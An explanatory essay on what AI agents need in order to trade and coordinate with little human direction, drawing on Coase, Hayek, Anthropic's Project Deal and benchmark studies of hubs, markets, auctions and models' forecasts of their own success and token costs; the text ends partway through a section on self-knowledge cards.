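# What AI Agents Need to Trade and Coordinate Without Human Direction

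## Agents, markets and the conditions for acting alone

An AI agent is a language model with tools, memory and a goal, which can take actions over many steps as well as answer questions. People already use agents to search for products, negotiate prices and pass work to other agents. When agents act for both buyer and seller, they form a market of their own. Research on these markets draws on the economics of prices and firms, older work on bidding between computer programs, and a few recent experiments.

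In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a classified market among 69 of its employees. Claude agents did all the buying and selling. In one sale, the agent for an employee named Rowan posted that it wanted any kind of bike and could spend up to $100. The agent for a colleague, Celine, offered a folding bike, about ten years old and in need of some care, for around $75. Rowan's agent cited the repairs and offered $55. Celine's agent proposed $65, and Rowan's agent accepted.

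Rowan and Celine are the principals, the term for the people or organisations that agents act for. Each model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, feedback and limits. Here the scaffold turned each employee's answers to a short interview into instructions, and called on agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Scaffolds can matter as much as models. In *MarketBench*, a test of agents as bidders for software work, one model completed 37 of 50 repairs with one scaffold and 24 with another (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026).

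The most Rowan would have paid and the least Celine would have accepted are their reservation prices. Both are private information, which one party knows and the others do not. Rowan's agent revealed its budget in its first message, but Celine's agent still asked for only $75.

Gains from trade are the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, summed over completed trades. Suppose the bike was worth $90 to Rowan and $30 to Celine. The sale creates $60 of gains at any price, and at $65 Celine gets $35 and Rowan $25. In another run of the same market, a smaller Claude model represented Celine and sold the bike for $38. With the same assumed values, Celine gains $8 and Rowan $52, still $60 in total. A weak negotiator therefore costs its own principal money. The two principals together lose only when a worthwhile sale falls through, or when a sale goes ahead even though the buyer values the item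 less than the seller does.

### Degrees of human direction

Under the tightest control, a person approves each deal. Rowan's agent, for example, could have found the bike, negotiated a lower price and then waited for Rowan to agree. Under looser control, the person sets limits beforehand, such as a budget or a lowest price, and the agent acts freely within them. Under the loosest, nobody steps in once the agents start. Project Deal worked this way. Its agents had budgets and instructions, but they could not consult their principals during a bidding war or before closing a deal. Anthropic added in a footnote that this is not how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.

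Approval uses up the human attention that the agent was supposed to save. Limits require less of it, but somebody has to think of them in advance. In *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that no principal can specify every case an agent might meet. They conclude that an agent has to learn when to act and when to defer. This is harder than obeying a budget, since an agent that spends $65 out of $100 has broken no rule, even if its principal would have wanted to hear about the faulty latch first.

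### Scattered knowledge and the cost of using a market

Much of the case for letting many parties trade, instead of having one planner assign everything, goes back to *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945). Hayek argued that the facts a planner would need are never all in one place. One person knows of an idle machine, another of surplus stock or a ship about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot give a planner this knowledge, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Decisions should therefore fall to the person on the spot. That person still needs to know how a local choice fits with everyone else's, and prices provide that information.

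In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because either a new use for it has appeared or a source of supply has gone, and it makes no difference to users which. Tin becomes more expensive, so they use less of it and turn to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows the original cause.

The argument may not carry over to AI agents. A person's knowledge of local circumstances is hard to extract, but software can be copied. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) lists the perfect copying of knowledge and strategies among the differences between agents and human traders. A company that runs a thousand copies of one model can read all their records, so it has little need for prices to gather that information. Fradkin and Krishnan consider a version of this objection and give two replies.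 First, even someone who knows a model's design cannot fully predict how well it will do on a particular task. Second, an agent also includes a scaffold, data and settings supplied by its operator, so knowledge is dispersed when the operator and the customer are different parties.

The second reply is stronger. An agent has private information only if it can see something about the task or its own equipment that the customer cannot, so uncertainty they share does not count. Fradkin and Krishnan accept this, writing that bidding adds little if an agent's estimate only restates, with noise, what the principal already knows. A modest amount of extra information would be enough to make bidding useful.

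Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. Within a firm, a worker changes departments because a manager says so, not because relative prices have changed. Coase's explanation was that using prices has a cost. His Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), lists what traders have to do: discover prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect what they get and arrange to settle disputes. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. A firm avoids many of them by replacing a long series of contracts with one in which the employee agrees to take directions within certain limits. The firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

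Transaction costs also determine which trades happen, since a trade isn't worth making if it costs more to arrange than it yields. The median price in Project Deal was $12, and an hour of haggling by a person could easily outweigh the gains from a sale that small.

The employment contract is also a model for an agent that works within limits. Coase reasoned that employers leave the details of the work open because they cannot forecast what they will want done, and they fill in those details later. A principal who gives an agent a budget and a purpose faces the same uncertainty, but if the agent acts alone, the principal leaves the details to the agent.

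### The claim that agents make trade cheap

Shahidi and colleagues observe that agents could perform the tasks on Coase's list, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, at very low marginal cost. If so, the line between what a firm makes and what it buys should shift. An agent can collect many quotes at once. It can also start bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027 and keep bargaining, because its time is not scarce in the way a person's is. Agents could also make it practical to use some market designs that economists have long admired but seldom used, such as matching schemes in which every participant ranks a very large number of options.

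This is a forecast from theory, and its direction is uncertain. Coase noted in a footnote to his original paper that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside a firm. The telephone, for example, makes firms smaller only if it lowers the first cost more than the second. Agents can monitor, schedule and assign work within a company as well as bargain outside it, so cheap agents might produce larger firms and fewer trades.

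Agents that save one party money or effort can also create problems for another. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, agents can write tailored job application letters for almost nothing, so employers receive so many that it becomes harder to pick the right candidate. Sellers may respond to well-informed agents by making their prices harder to compare. Bargaining also uses computing power, and where more computing power leads to a better result, the cost of using an agent may rise with the stakes. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question, which seems right.

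Low transaction costs have also depended on a good deal of regulation. Stock and produce exchanges, which economists often cite as nearly perfect markets, set rules for what members may trade, when, and how they must settle. Coase called these rules a private law and held that fast trading would be impossible without them. On that view, however capable the traders are, keeping transaction costs low depends partly on rules that someone has to write.

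### Bidding between programs before language models

Computer scientists had programs bidding for work decades ago. In contracting protocols, one program announced a job and others made offers for it. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, in their "agoric" papers of 1988, proposed that programs trade computing resources with one another. Michael Wellman's market-oriented programming of 1993 divided resources by computing the prices at which supply meets demand in an artificial economy. Fradkin and Krishnan note that such mechanisms work when bidders can price their own costs and constraints accurately. A designer can ensure this by writing a program's costs into it.

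A related line of work relied on selection. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes the "Hayek machine", in which small programs bid for the right to act and collect the reward that follows. A program that keeps overpaying loses wealth, which limits how much it can bid. This selection takes many rounds, but a language-model agent quoting for a job unlike any it has done has to get the estimate roughly right the first time.

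### Three published lists of requirements

Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, both at the company Fewsats, asked what stops an agent from doing business on the internet. They say agents need identity and authorization, service discovery, interfaces, and payment systems. In their example, an imaginary founder named Sam turns a sales dashboard into a product and has to register a web address, rent servers and collect subscriptions. People find such services through colleagues, conferences and advertisements, which do not ordinarily reach agents. They suggest a registry that lists, in machine-readable form, what each service does, what it costs and how to connect to it. Web interfaces are also a poor fit for agents, because they spread information over many screens to suit human attention, while an agent could take it all in one response. Identity checks and card payments deliberately shut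 out automated users. The paper describes how web services work and does not test any agents, so it is better evidence of where the obstacles are than of how much trade they prevent.

Imas and Krishnan took up this question after an experiment in which agents mostly failed to barter in larger groups but completed every trade once they had money and an exchange. Their essay names five institutions: identity and roles, settlement and payment, pricing and quote formats, reputation, and marketplaces and clearinghouses. They say the list is far from exhaustive.

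According to Fradkin and Krishnan, a bidding agent needs an informative signal of whether it can complete a task and what the attempt will cost. If a job pays only on success, and each attempt costs $1 and works half the time, the break-even bid is $2. An agent that believes it will succeed nine times in ten bids $1.11, undercuts a rival that knows its own odds, and loses 44 cents per attempt on average. The customer also loses if the rival was the better worker. All six models in the test misjudged both their odds of success and how many tokens (the units of text by which model use is priced) they would use.

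Rohit Krishnan co-wrote two of the lists, and Andrey Fradkin is also an author of *The Coasean Singularity*, so the lists' agreement about reputation, for example, should not count as separate confirmation. None of the lists includes knowing what the principal wants, which Shahidi and colleagues treat as the core problem in designing an agent. The checklist below adds that requirement, along with inspection and disputes from Coase, and compares each requirement with what the employees' market had in place.

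| | Requirement | Source | In Project Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must know | Their own chance of completing a job, and its cost | Fradkin and Krishnan | Hardly needed, since most sales were of existing goods |
| | What the principal wants, including the reservation price | Shahidi and colleagues | An interview of under ten minutes |
| | When to stop and ask | Shahidi and colleagues | Impossible once trading began |
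| Agents must communicate | What they offer, where other agents can find it | Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino | Posts in a shared Slack channel |
| | Prices and terms that both sides read the same way | Imas and Krishnan | Ordinary conversation, with no fixed protocol |
| | Some private information, while holding back the rest | Shahidi and colleagues | Each agent's own choice |
| | Enough about their plans for others to fit in with them | Hayek | Hardly needed, since agents shared no large job |
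| The market must supply | Proof of who an agent is and what it may agree to | Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino; Imas and Krishnan | All the principals were colleagues |
| | A means of payment | Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino; Imas and Krishnan | A $100 budget each; the company settled up by gift card |
| | A meeting place and a rule for matching trades | Imas and Krishnan | Software that called on agents at random |
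| | Inspection, reputation, escrow (a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the work) and a way to settle disputes | Fradkin and Krishnan; Imas and Krishnan; Coase | A promise from the company to honour deals; owners met to swap goods |
| | Protection against manipulation | Shahidi and colleagues | Little, in a market of friendly volunteers |

The conditions in the right-hand column help explain why 186 deals went through with so few supporting mechanisms. The participants worked for the same employer, which held the money and backed the deals, and they could inspect an item, such as a bike, before taking it home. Agents that trade for strangers would need substitutes for all these conditions.

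Some of these requirements can substitute for others. An agent that misjudges its own ability is less dangerous in a market that scores bids against past results, as Fradkin and Krishnan propose. In *Agora* (2026), an auction for assigning tasks to agents, a separate calibrator corrected much of the models' overconfidence. Knowledge of the principal seems harder to replace. When an agent buys the wrong thing at a fair price, the bids and payment look normal, and the person who receives the purchase is the first to notice the mistake.

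## Choosing between one agent, a manager and a market

In Project Deal every agent had its own principal and its own goods, so a market was the natural arrangement. Many users instead have one job and several models that could do it. Rohit Krishnan's essay *Why Coase needs Hayek*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes three ways to organise them. One strong model can do the whole job. A central agent, or hub, can act as manager, splitting the job, giving the parts to other agents and assembling the results. Or the agents can bid for the job, and a rule picks the winner.

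An agent working alone has to keep track of the whole problem, with no other agent to catch an early mistake. A manager has to divide the job before anyone has solved it and know what a good combination of the parts would look like. If it gets either wrong, competent workers can still produce a bad answer. A market doesn't have to divide the job, but it needs bids that help show which agents can do the work, and a way to detect a failure and reassign the job.

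### When a manager helps

Krishnan notes that current agent software mostly follows the hub design. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when this design improves performance. The study ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, with the same tools and a matched budget of steps. On financial research questions, a hub raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. In a planning game based on Minecraft, it cut the score from 0.568 to 0.282.

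In records of the game, an agent working alone built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. The hub went wrong by giving the recipe to one worker, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do, and the messages used up budget that the task needed. Financial research is easier to divide because one worker can read company filings while another searches the news. On software repairs, every team structure did 2 to 15 percent worse than a single agent, though each configuration attempted only 20 repairs.

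A team often uses more computing power than one agent, and that alone can explain a better score. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compared an organisation of eight agents with a single agent that had to write as many tokens before it could submit an answer. On the 11 benchmarks where the organisation had beaten an ordinary single agent, the agent with the extra tokens closed about four fifths of the gap. Over all 14 benchmarks, the organisation led by less than a point. Its lead was larger in a simulated business, where it finished with $1.44 million against the single agent's $1.25 million, but in a betting test it lost 23 percent of its money while the single agent lost 4 percent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that one agent tied with a team built around a planner and an executor, even when the team had two to three times the computing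 power.

One agent with a generous budget is therefore the default choice. A hub has a good chance of doing better when the parts of a job are clearly separate, or when the answer is urgent and several workers can work at the same time.

### A cheap agent and a better one

The case for a market starts from differences between agents that the principal cannot see. Fradkin and Krishnan make it with a small model of two agents. Agent H costs more than agent L and succeeds more often, but some tasks suit L better. Suppose a completed task is worth 10, L costs 1 per attempt and H costs 3. L succeeds on half of all tasks and H on 80 percent, independently of each other.

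Giving every task to H yields 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5.0 on average, and giving every task to L yields 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.0. Running both at once and keeping whichever answer works completes 90 percent of the tasks at a cost of 4 per task, which yields 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5.0. This equals the yield from H alone because adding L raises both the average value of completed tasks and the cost by 1.

Now suppose each agent can tell before bidding whether it can do a task, and the principal pays only for success. Agents that can do the task bid their cost, and the others stay out. L wins the half of the tasks that it can do. H takes the 40 percent that it can do and L cannot. Nobody bids on the remaining 10 percent. The yield is 0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.5 × 0.8 × (10 − 3) = 7.3. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that such a market never does worse than the three fixed rules, because it never hires the wrong agent, pays two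 agents for one result or pays for a failed attempt.

All of this depends on what the agents know. If both claim that they can do everything, L bids 1, H bids 3, and L wins every time. The market then yields 4.0, less than using H for every task. L also loses money, since it spends 1 on every task and receives 1 on only half of them. L could break even by bidding 2, but it would still win every task, because H has to bid 3.75 to break even. If the buyer takes the lowest bid, then, it isn't enough for agents to know their average success rates. Either the buyer has to consider the chance of success as well as the price, or the agents have to recognise which particular tasks they can't do.

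The agents don't have to refuse every task they would fail. If L accepts every task it can do, and H takes whatever L refuses, the market does better than H alone once L refuses a third of the tasks it would fail.

A simpler rule, which Fradkin and Krishnan leave out of the comparison, needs no bids. The principal gives each task to L, checks the result and calls H only if L has failed. This completes 90 percent of the tasks at an average cost of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, for a yield of 6.5.

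| Rule | Tasks completed | Average cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always H | 80% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Always L | 50% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Both at once | 90% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| L first, then H if L fails | 90% | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Market, agents know what they can do | 90% | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| Market, agents claim everything | 50% | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Retrying after a failure provides about two thirds of the market's advantage over H, if checking is cheap and reliable and there is time for a second attempt. These conditions often hold for code that comes with tests, but less often for a legal opinion.

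The result also depends on the assumption that H's and L's successes are independent. If H could do every task that L can, the ideal market would still save money and yield 6.6, but it would complete only 80 percent of the tasks, the same as H alone. A market can complete more work than its best member only if other members can do tasks that the best one can't.

### A live test on 50 software tasks

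Fradkin and Krishnan also built a working version with six models. The tasks were 50 bug reports and similar issues from open-source Python projects. Each model bid on every task by submitting a price, an estimated chance of success and an estimated completion time. Software scored each bid by multiplying the estimated chance of success by the value left after paying the price, then subtracting an expected penalty for failure and the expected running cost. The model with the highest score could submit one patch, without running any tests first. If the patch failed, a different model made the second and last attempt. The operator paid all the running costs, so this was a routing system modelled on a market, with no outside sellers.

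The market solved 29 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 24 when it worked alone in the same scaffold, also with two attempts per task. Both solved 18 of the tasks, and neither solved 15. The comparison rests on the other 17, of which the market solved 11 and GPT-5.2 solved 6. A fair coin tossed 17 times gives a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The market also used a third more tokens, partly because several models had to read each task before bidding.

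To test whether bidding explained the market's lead, Fradkin and Krishnan kept the six models and the second attempt but replaced the bids with a central router. In one call, GPT-5.2-pro read the task descriptions and some notes on each model, then assigned the work directly. With the router, the system solved 27 tasks, while the market solved 23 when run again for comparison. Since the system did no worse without bids, they attribute the market's original lead mainly to the variety of models, which let a different model take over when one failed. The bids predicted success poorly. In the second run, Google's Gemini model kept winning tasks with overconfident bids and then failing them.

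Even this explanation is tentative, because the runs that solved 29 and 23 tasks used nominally the same market. The gap of six between them is larger than both the market's lead over GPT-5.2 in the first comparison and the router's lead over the market in the second. In another run, each model saw a summary of its own record before bidding, and the market solved 28 tasks. Since 28 is between 23 and 29, this result doesn't show that the summaries helped. Ranking the methods would require many more tasks or many repetitions of these 50.

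The scaffold made a bigger difference than any of this. GPT-5.2 solved 35 of the tasks in a different scaffold with twice the time limit, but it used 321 million tokens, compared with 5.8 million for the whole market run. Fradkin and Krishnan see this gap as an argument for markets, since a good allocation rule would reserve the token-heavy method for tasks that need it, but a good router would also do this.

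### One agent, a hub and a market on 15 tasks

The comparison in Strange Loop Canon adds a hub. Krishnan wrote 15 tasks: five in coding, five in reasoning and five in synthesis, which involved framing a question and weighing trade-offs. The hub divided each task among three workers, criticised their answers and revised the result. In the market, three models bid for each task and a judge assessed the winner's answer. If the answer was bad, another model could try. The models' reputations carried over from task to task.

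| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 | Coding |
| Hub | 6.7 | $5.33 | One coding task that split cleanly |
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 | Reasoning |

The model working alone won two of the five coding tasks and tied on another. These tasks rewarded a single design, such as one data structure for a whole program. The hub won a task that involved reorganising existing code, where one worker could tidy the input checks and another the discount rules. The market won one coding task, but 4 of its 15 coding runs ended without any model taking the job. On reasoning tasks, the market scored 7.1, against 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the hub. Much of that lead came from one probability problem, for which only the market's runs produced the correct answer.

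With so few tasks, one problem can decide a ranking. If one of the five reasoning tasks scored 10 under one arrangement and 0 under another, their averages on those tasks would differ by two points, which is the market's entire lead. Over all 15 tasks, the same problem would create a gap of 0.67, more than the half point that separates the hub from the other two. Krishnan acknowledges the small sample. The cost difference is harder to dismiss, since the hub cost four times as much as the market, and dividing, criticising and revising would add to the cost of most tasks.

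A more basic objection, from a reader of Strange Loop Canon, is that only the market had a judge and a second attempt, so the bidding may have contributed nothing. Krishnan replied that the aim was to let a group of models organise themselves, and that the market was never meant to put a value on the work. This reply concedes most of the objection. In the two-agent example, a check and a second attempt raise the yield from 5.0 to 6.5 without any bids. Krishnan also concludes that markets do well when an independent second try is worth more than one continuous line of thought, which is consistent with the objection. A fairer comparison would give the single model and the hub the same judge and second attempt as the market.

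### Economy of Minds

In the live test, models were bad at predicting their own success. Another approach is to let agents act and see which ones make money. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revived the Hayek machine with language models in place of its small bidding programs. The agents all run on the same model and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each agent uses one of its prompts, the wake-up condition, to judge whether the current situation calls for it. Among the agents that wake up, the one with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its action earns.

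Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 4, each acts at a different stage, and a correct final answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 3 from the executor. The executor pays that 3 and receives 4 from the verifier, who collects the 10. The planner and executor each gain 1 and the verifier gains 6. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 4 and the other two still gain 1. A verifier that keeps acting on bad work eventually goes bankrupt, and the executor then has to produce something that another agent will pay for. Money therefore reaches agents early in the chain without anyone judging their contributions.

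The agents also pay rent between tasks. The system deletes those whose wealth falls below zero, replaces them with amended versions, and makes modified copies of the richest. A new agent's bid is set slightly above its rivals' at the first auction it can enter, so that it gets at least one trial, and never changes afterward. Prices therefore don't reflect an agent's estimate of its own ability on a given task, and the information about ability comes from which agents survive. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) instead has agents learn what to bid. Its agents filled similar roles but differed in cost and prompts, so competition was imperfect and they could stay profitable.

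Qi and colleagues tested their economy in five fields. On a set of mathematics problems, agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, improved from 15.9 to 57.0 percent in the best run, but the average across runs was 43.9. A single agent with the same model and no limits on its output scored 51.9. In financial research, the economy averaged 52.5 percent against 45.0 for a single agent, even though the single agent had all the tools and each member of the economy had only one.

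In finance, the researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. The average fell from 52.5 to 48.0 without the auction, to 33.5 without copies of successful agents, and to 26.0 without replacements for failed ones. Selection therefore contributed much more than bidding. But selection also needs a supply of practice tasks with a clear measure of success, which a principal with a single unusual job does not have. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that the societies had 10 to 17 agents and had not yet been compared with single models on equal computing budgets. That comparison is important because teams elsewhere have lost much of their advantage when budgets were equal.

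### Plans as bids

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to avoid asking agents for self-assessments. Each agent bids with a short plan for the task. The system estimates the cost from the agent's price per token and the plan's length, because longer plans tend to lead to longer and less reliable work. It estimates the value from a statistical measure of how much information the plan contains and from scores out of five given by all the agents, including the bidder. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Any agent cheaper than the provisional winner may then revise its plan after seeing winning and losing plans from similar past tasks, and it takes the job if its new plan scores better.

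The tests used four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, on 753 search and coding tasks that take people a few seconds to an hour. The smallest model was about 90 percent as accurate as the largest on the easiest tasks but only about 21 percent as accurate on the hardest, so the choice of model mattered more on harder tasks. The auction scored 67.3 percent on search and 61.1 percent on coding, while the largest model alone scored 63.8 and 58.4 percent. The auction also gave the largest model 52 percent less work and cut total cost by 35 percent. None of the four existing routers tested, which choose a model mostly from the task description, beat the largest model's overall accuracy in either field.

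The accuracy gains were possible because the models failed on different tasks. The largest model sometimes answered from memory when it should have searched, or skipped basic checks, and these mistakes were often visible in its plan before any work began. This is evidence that the task-specific information required by the two-agent model exists, although here the other agents and a scoring formula extract it, so the bidder doesn't have to know it. Fradkin and Krishnan do not count the system as a true market because no agent prices its own chance of success. It is closer to a hub that asks for proposals before assigning work. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so savings of this size may not carry over to them.

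### The operator who owns every model

A company that runs all the models itself could skip the auction and assign new tasks based on how well each model did on past ones. Bids would improve on this only if an agent could predict its own performance better than an observer can, and there is little evidence of that so far.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to predict from a question alone whether each of them would answer it correctly. The two models predicted Qwen's success about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's. If a model had private access to its own abilities, it should have predicted its own success better than the other model did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested predictions of behaviour more generally. Given a record of a model's past behaviour, an outside model's predictions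 had a correlation of 0.28 with what the model went on to do, compared with 0.19 for the model's own predictions from the same record.

These comparisons may hide some private knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) notes that when two models tend to fail on the same questions, each can predict the other's failures from its own. A model may therefore have private knowledge even if an outsider predicts its failures just as accurately. The questions on which models differ are the informative ones, and they are also where the choice of model matters. Still, an operator can use only the knowledge that shows up in a bid, and in the live test a router without bids did at least as well.

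Theory offers more support for Fradkin and Krishnan's point about agents from outside operators. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) argue that a central router bears the risk of failure, while the suppliers know more about their models. The router must also test every new model before using it. In the paper's auction, suppliers state a chance of success and a cost, and the one offering the highest expected surplus wins. The winner receives the value of the task only if the buyer accepts the answer, and pays the runner-up's surplus either way.

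With the numbers used earlier and no task-specific knowledge, H offers a surplus of 5 and L offers 4, so H wins, as it should. If L falsely claims a 90 percent success rate, it offers 8 and wins. It then receives 5 when it succeeds and owes 5 when it fails. These average to zero at its true success rate, so after its running cost of 1, L now loses 1 on average by exaggerating. It would lose just as much if it honestly overestimated its success rate to the same degree, but the task would still have gone to the wrong agent.

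Chen and colleagues tested the auction on past answers from 11 models of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation. It balanced quality and cost better than five centralised routers on all six sets of questions, though the margin was tiny on some. The suppliers were small prediction programs trained on the same kind of records an operator would hold, so the result supports dividing the prediction work among suppliers but does not show that real suppliers know things the operator could not find out.

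For a company with its own models and good records, a router or a cheap first attempt followed by a check is a more sensible starting point than an auction. An auction becomes more useful when the sellers are independent and keep changing their prompts, tools and data, because the buyer's measurements of them go out of date. Krishnan expects agents to become more different as they accumulate their own memories. That would strengthen the case for bidding even inside one company, if the agents can turn those differences into accurate bids.

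## What agents must know about their own ability and costs

To bid for a job that pays only on success, an agent must forecast its chance of success and the cost of trying. Success here means that the buyer accepts the result. Chen and colleagues design their auction around acceptance, since a correct answer earns nothing if the buyer's check wrongly rejects it. The cost is mostly tokens, which the agent pays for even if the attempt fails.

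### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts of success is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) across all tasks. Lower is better. An agent that completes 8 tasks out of 10 and says 80 percent every time scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16.

Anyone who knows the agent's average success rate, or base rate, could make that forecast without reading the tasks, so 0.16 is the baseline to beat. Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the agent's score to this baseline. An agent that forecasts a 90 percent chance of success on each of the eight tasks it completes and 30 percent on each of the two it fails scores 0.026, a skill of 0.84. Forecasting either 60 percent or 100 percent for every task scores 0.20, a skill of −0.25.

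The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual success rates. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. An agent that always forecasts an 80 percent chance of success, and succeeds 80 percent of the time, has perfect calibration but no discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

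### Six models and 93 software tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan tested forecasts on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the collection of software repairs that also supplied the 50 tasks in their live market test. Each task comes with tests that check whether a fix works. They gave six models, all from the second half of 2025, the problem statement and the commands for running the tests. They asked each model for the probability of completing the task correctly in one attempt and the total number of tokens a full attempt would use. They then compared the answers with real runs in a strong scaffold, in which a model could use a command line, run tests and revise its work.

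| Model | Pass rate | Average stated chance | Tokens used | Tokens forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 35,820 | 14,774 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 53,085 | 18,333 | +0.018 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | 55,969 | 1,801 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | 3,970 | 2,647 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | 25,036 | 2,909 | −0.195 |
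| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | 28,276 | 2,595 | −0.305 |

The six models had similar pass rates, from 75.3 to 80.6 percent, but their average stated chances of success ranged from 61.4 to 92.9 percent. Gemini was overconfident by 12 percentage points, and the three GPT models were underconfident by 13 to 17. Only the two Claude models' forecasts predicted success better than the model's average pass rate would have, and only slightly. For the other four models, a buyer would have done better to use the average pass rate.

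All six models underestimated their token use. GPT-5.2-pro used 1.5 times its forecast and the Claude models two to three times theirs. GPT-5.2 used almost 9 times its forecast, GPT-5-mini 11 times and Gemini 31 times.

Some of this error may come from what the models were told. Fradkin and Krishnan's list of what the models saw includes nothing about the scaffold. A model that expected to write a single patch without running tests would reasonably forecast fewer tokens and a lower chance of success. GPT-5.2 forecast an average 63 percent chance of success, which was too low for the strong scaffold but would have been too high for the weaker one in the live market test, where GPT-5.2 solved fewer than half the tasks. A bidder therefore needs to know what tools it will have as well as what its model can do.

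### From forecasts to bids

Fradkin and Krishnan next turned the forecasts into bids in a simulated auction, with a $2 penalty for failure. An agent with success probability p always pays for its tokens, receives its price with probability p and pays the penalty with probability 1 − p. It breaks even at

bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p.

Each auction had one bidder and a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, drawn uniformly at random between $0 and $1. If the model bid below the reserve price, it got the job and was paid the reserve price. Its bid therefore affected whether it won but not how much it was paid. The model could do no better than bid its break-even price, because a higher bid risked losing profitable jobs and a lower one risked winning unprofitable jobs.

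Suppose an attempt costs $0.10. At p = 0.9 the bid is (0.10 + 0.20) / 0.9 = $0.33, which beats the reserve about two times in three. At p = 0.6 the bid is (0.10 + 0.80) / 0.6 = $1.50, which never wins. An agent that puts its chances at 70 percent or lower can never win, because it bids at least $1.

| Model | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
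| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 completed the same share of tasks, but Gemini won 84.6 percent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4 percent. The bidding formula explains most of this gap. Even if tokens are free, it gives a bid of about $0.15 at Gemini's average forecast of 92.9 percent and $1.16 at GPT-5.2's average of 63.2 percent. A $0.15 bid wins 85 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2 could win only when its forecast for a task was well above its average. GPT-5-mini had an even lower average forecast but won more often than GPT-5.2, so its forecasts must have varied more from task to task.

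Errors in forecasting token costs mattered less here than errors in forecasting the chance of success. With p = 0.9, an agent that forecasts a cost of $0.01 when the true figure is $0.10 lowers its bid from $0.33 to $0.23. An agent that forecasts an 80 percent chance of success when the true chance is 90 percent raises its bid from $0.33 to $0.63. The large penalty for failure causes this difference. If failure carried no penalty and the tokens for a job cost $50, an agent that underestimated its token use tenfold could lose far more on the job.

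Gemini also had the largest reported profit, 30 cents per task, but this is doubtful evidence that overconfidence is profitable. An agent that bids $0.15 on every task and completes 80.6 percent of them collects about 39 cents per task and owes about 33 cents in penalties. That leaves 6 cents before paying for tokens. The reported profit makes sense if the simulation left out the penalty when it added up the results. Otherwise Gemini must have bid high on nearly all the tasks it went on to fail, which is hard to reconcile with its negative skill.

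### Why better calibration barely raised profit

Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a "self-knowledge card" before asking for its forecasts again. The card listed the model's pass rate on the other tasks, its average forecast, and how far its token use had exceeded its estimates. If at least five of those tasks came from the same software project as the one being forecast, the card also included the model's record on them. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed that it had passed 81.5 percent of the other 92 tasks, had forecast 76.6 percent, and typically used 2.4 times the tokens it estimated.

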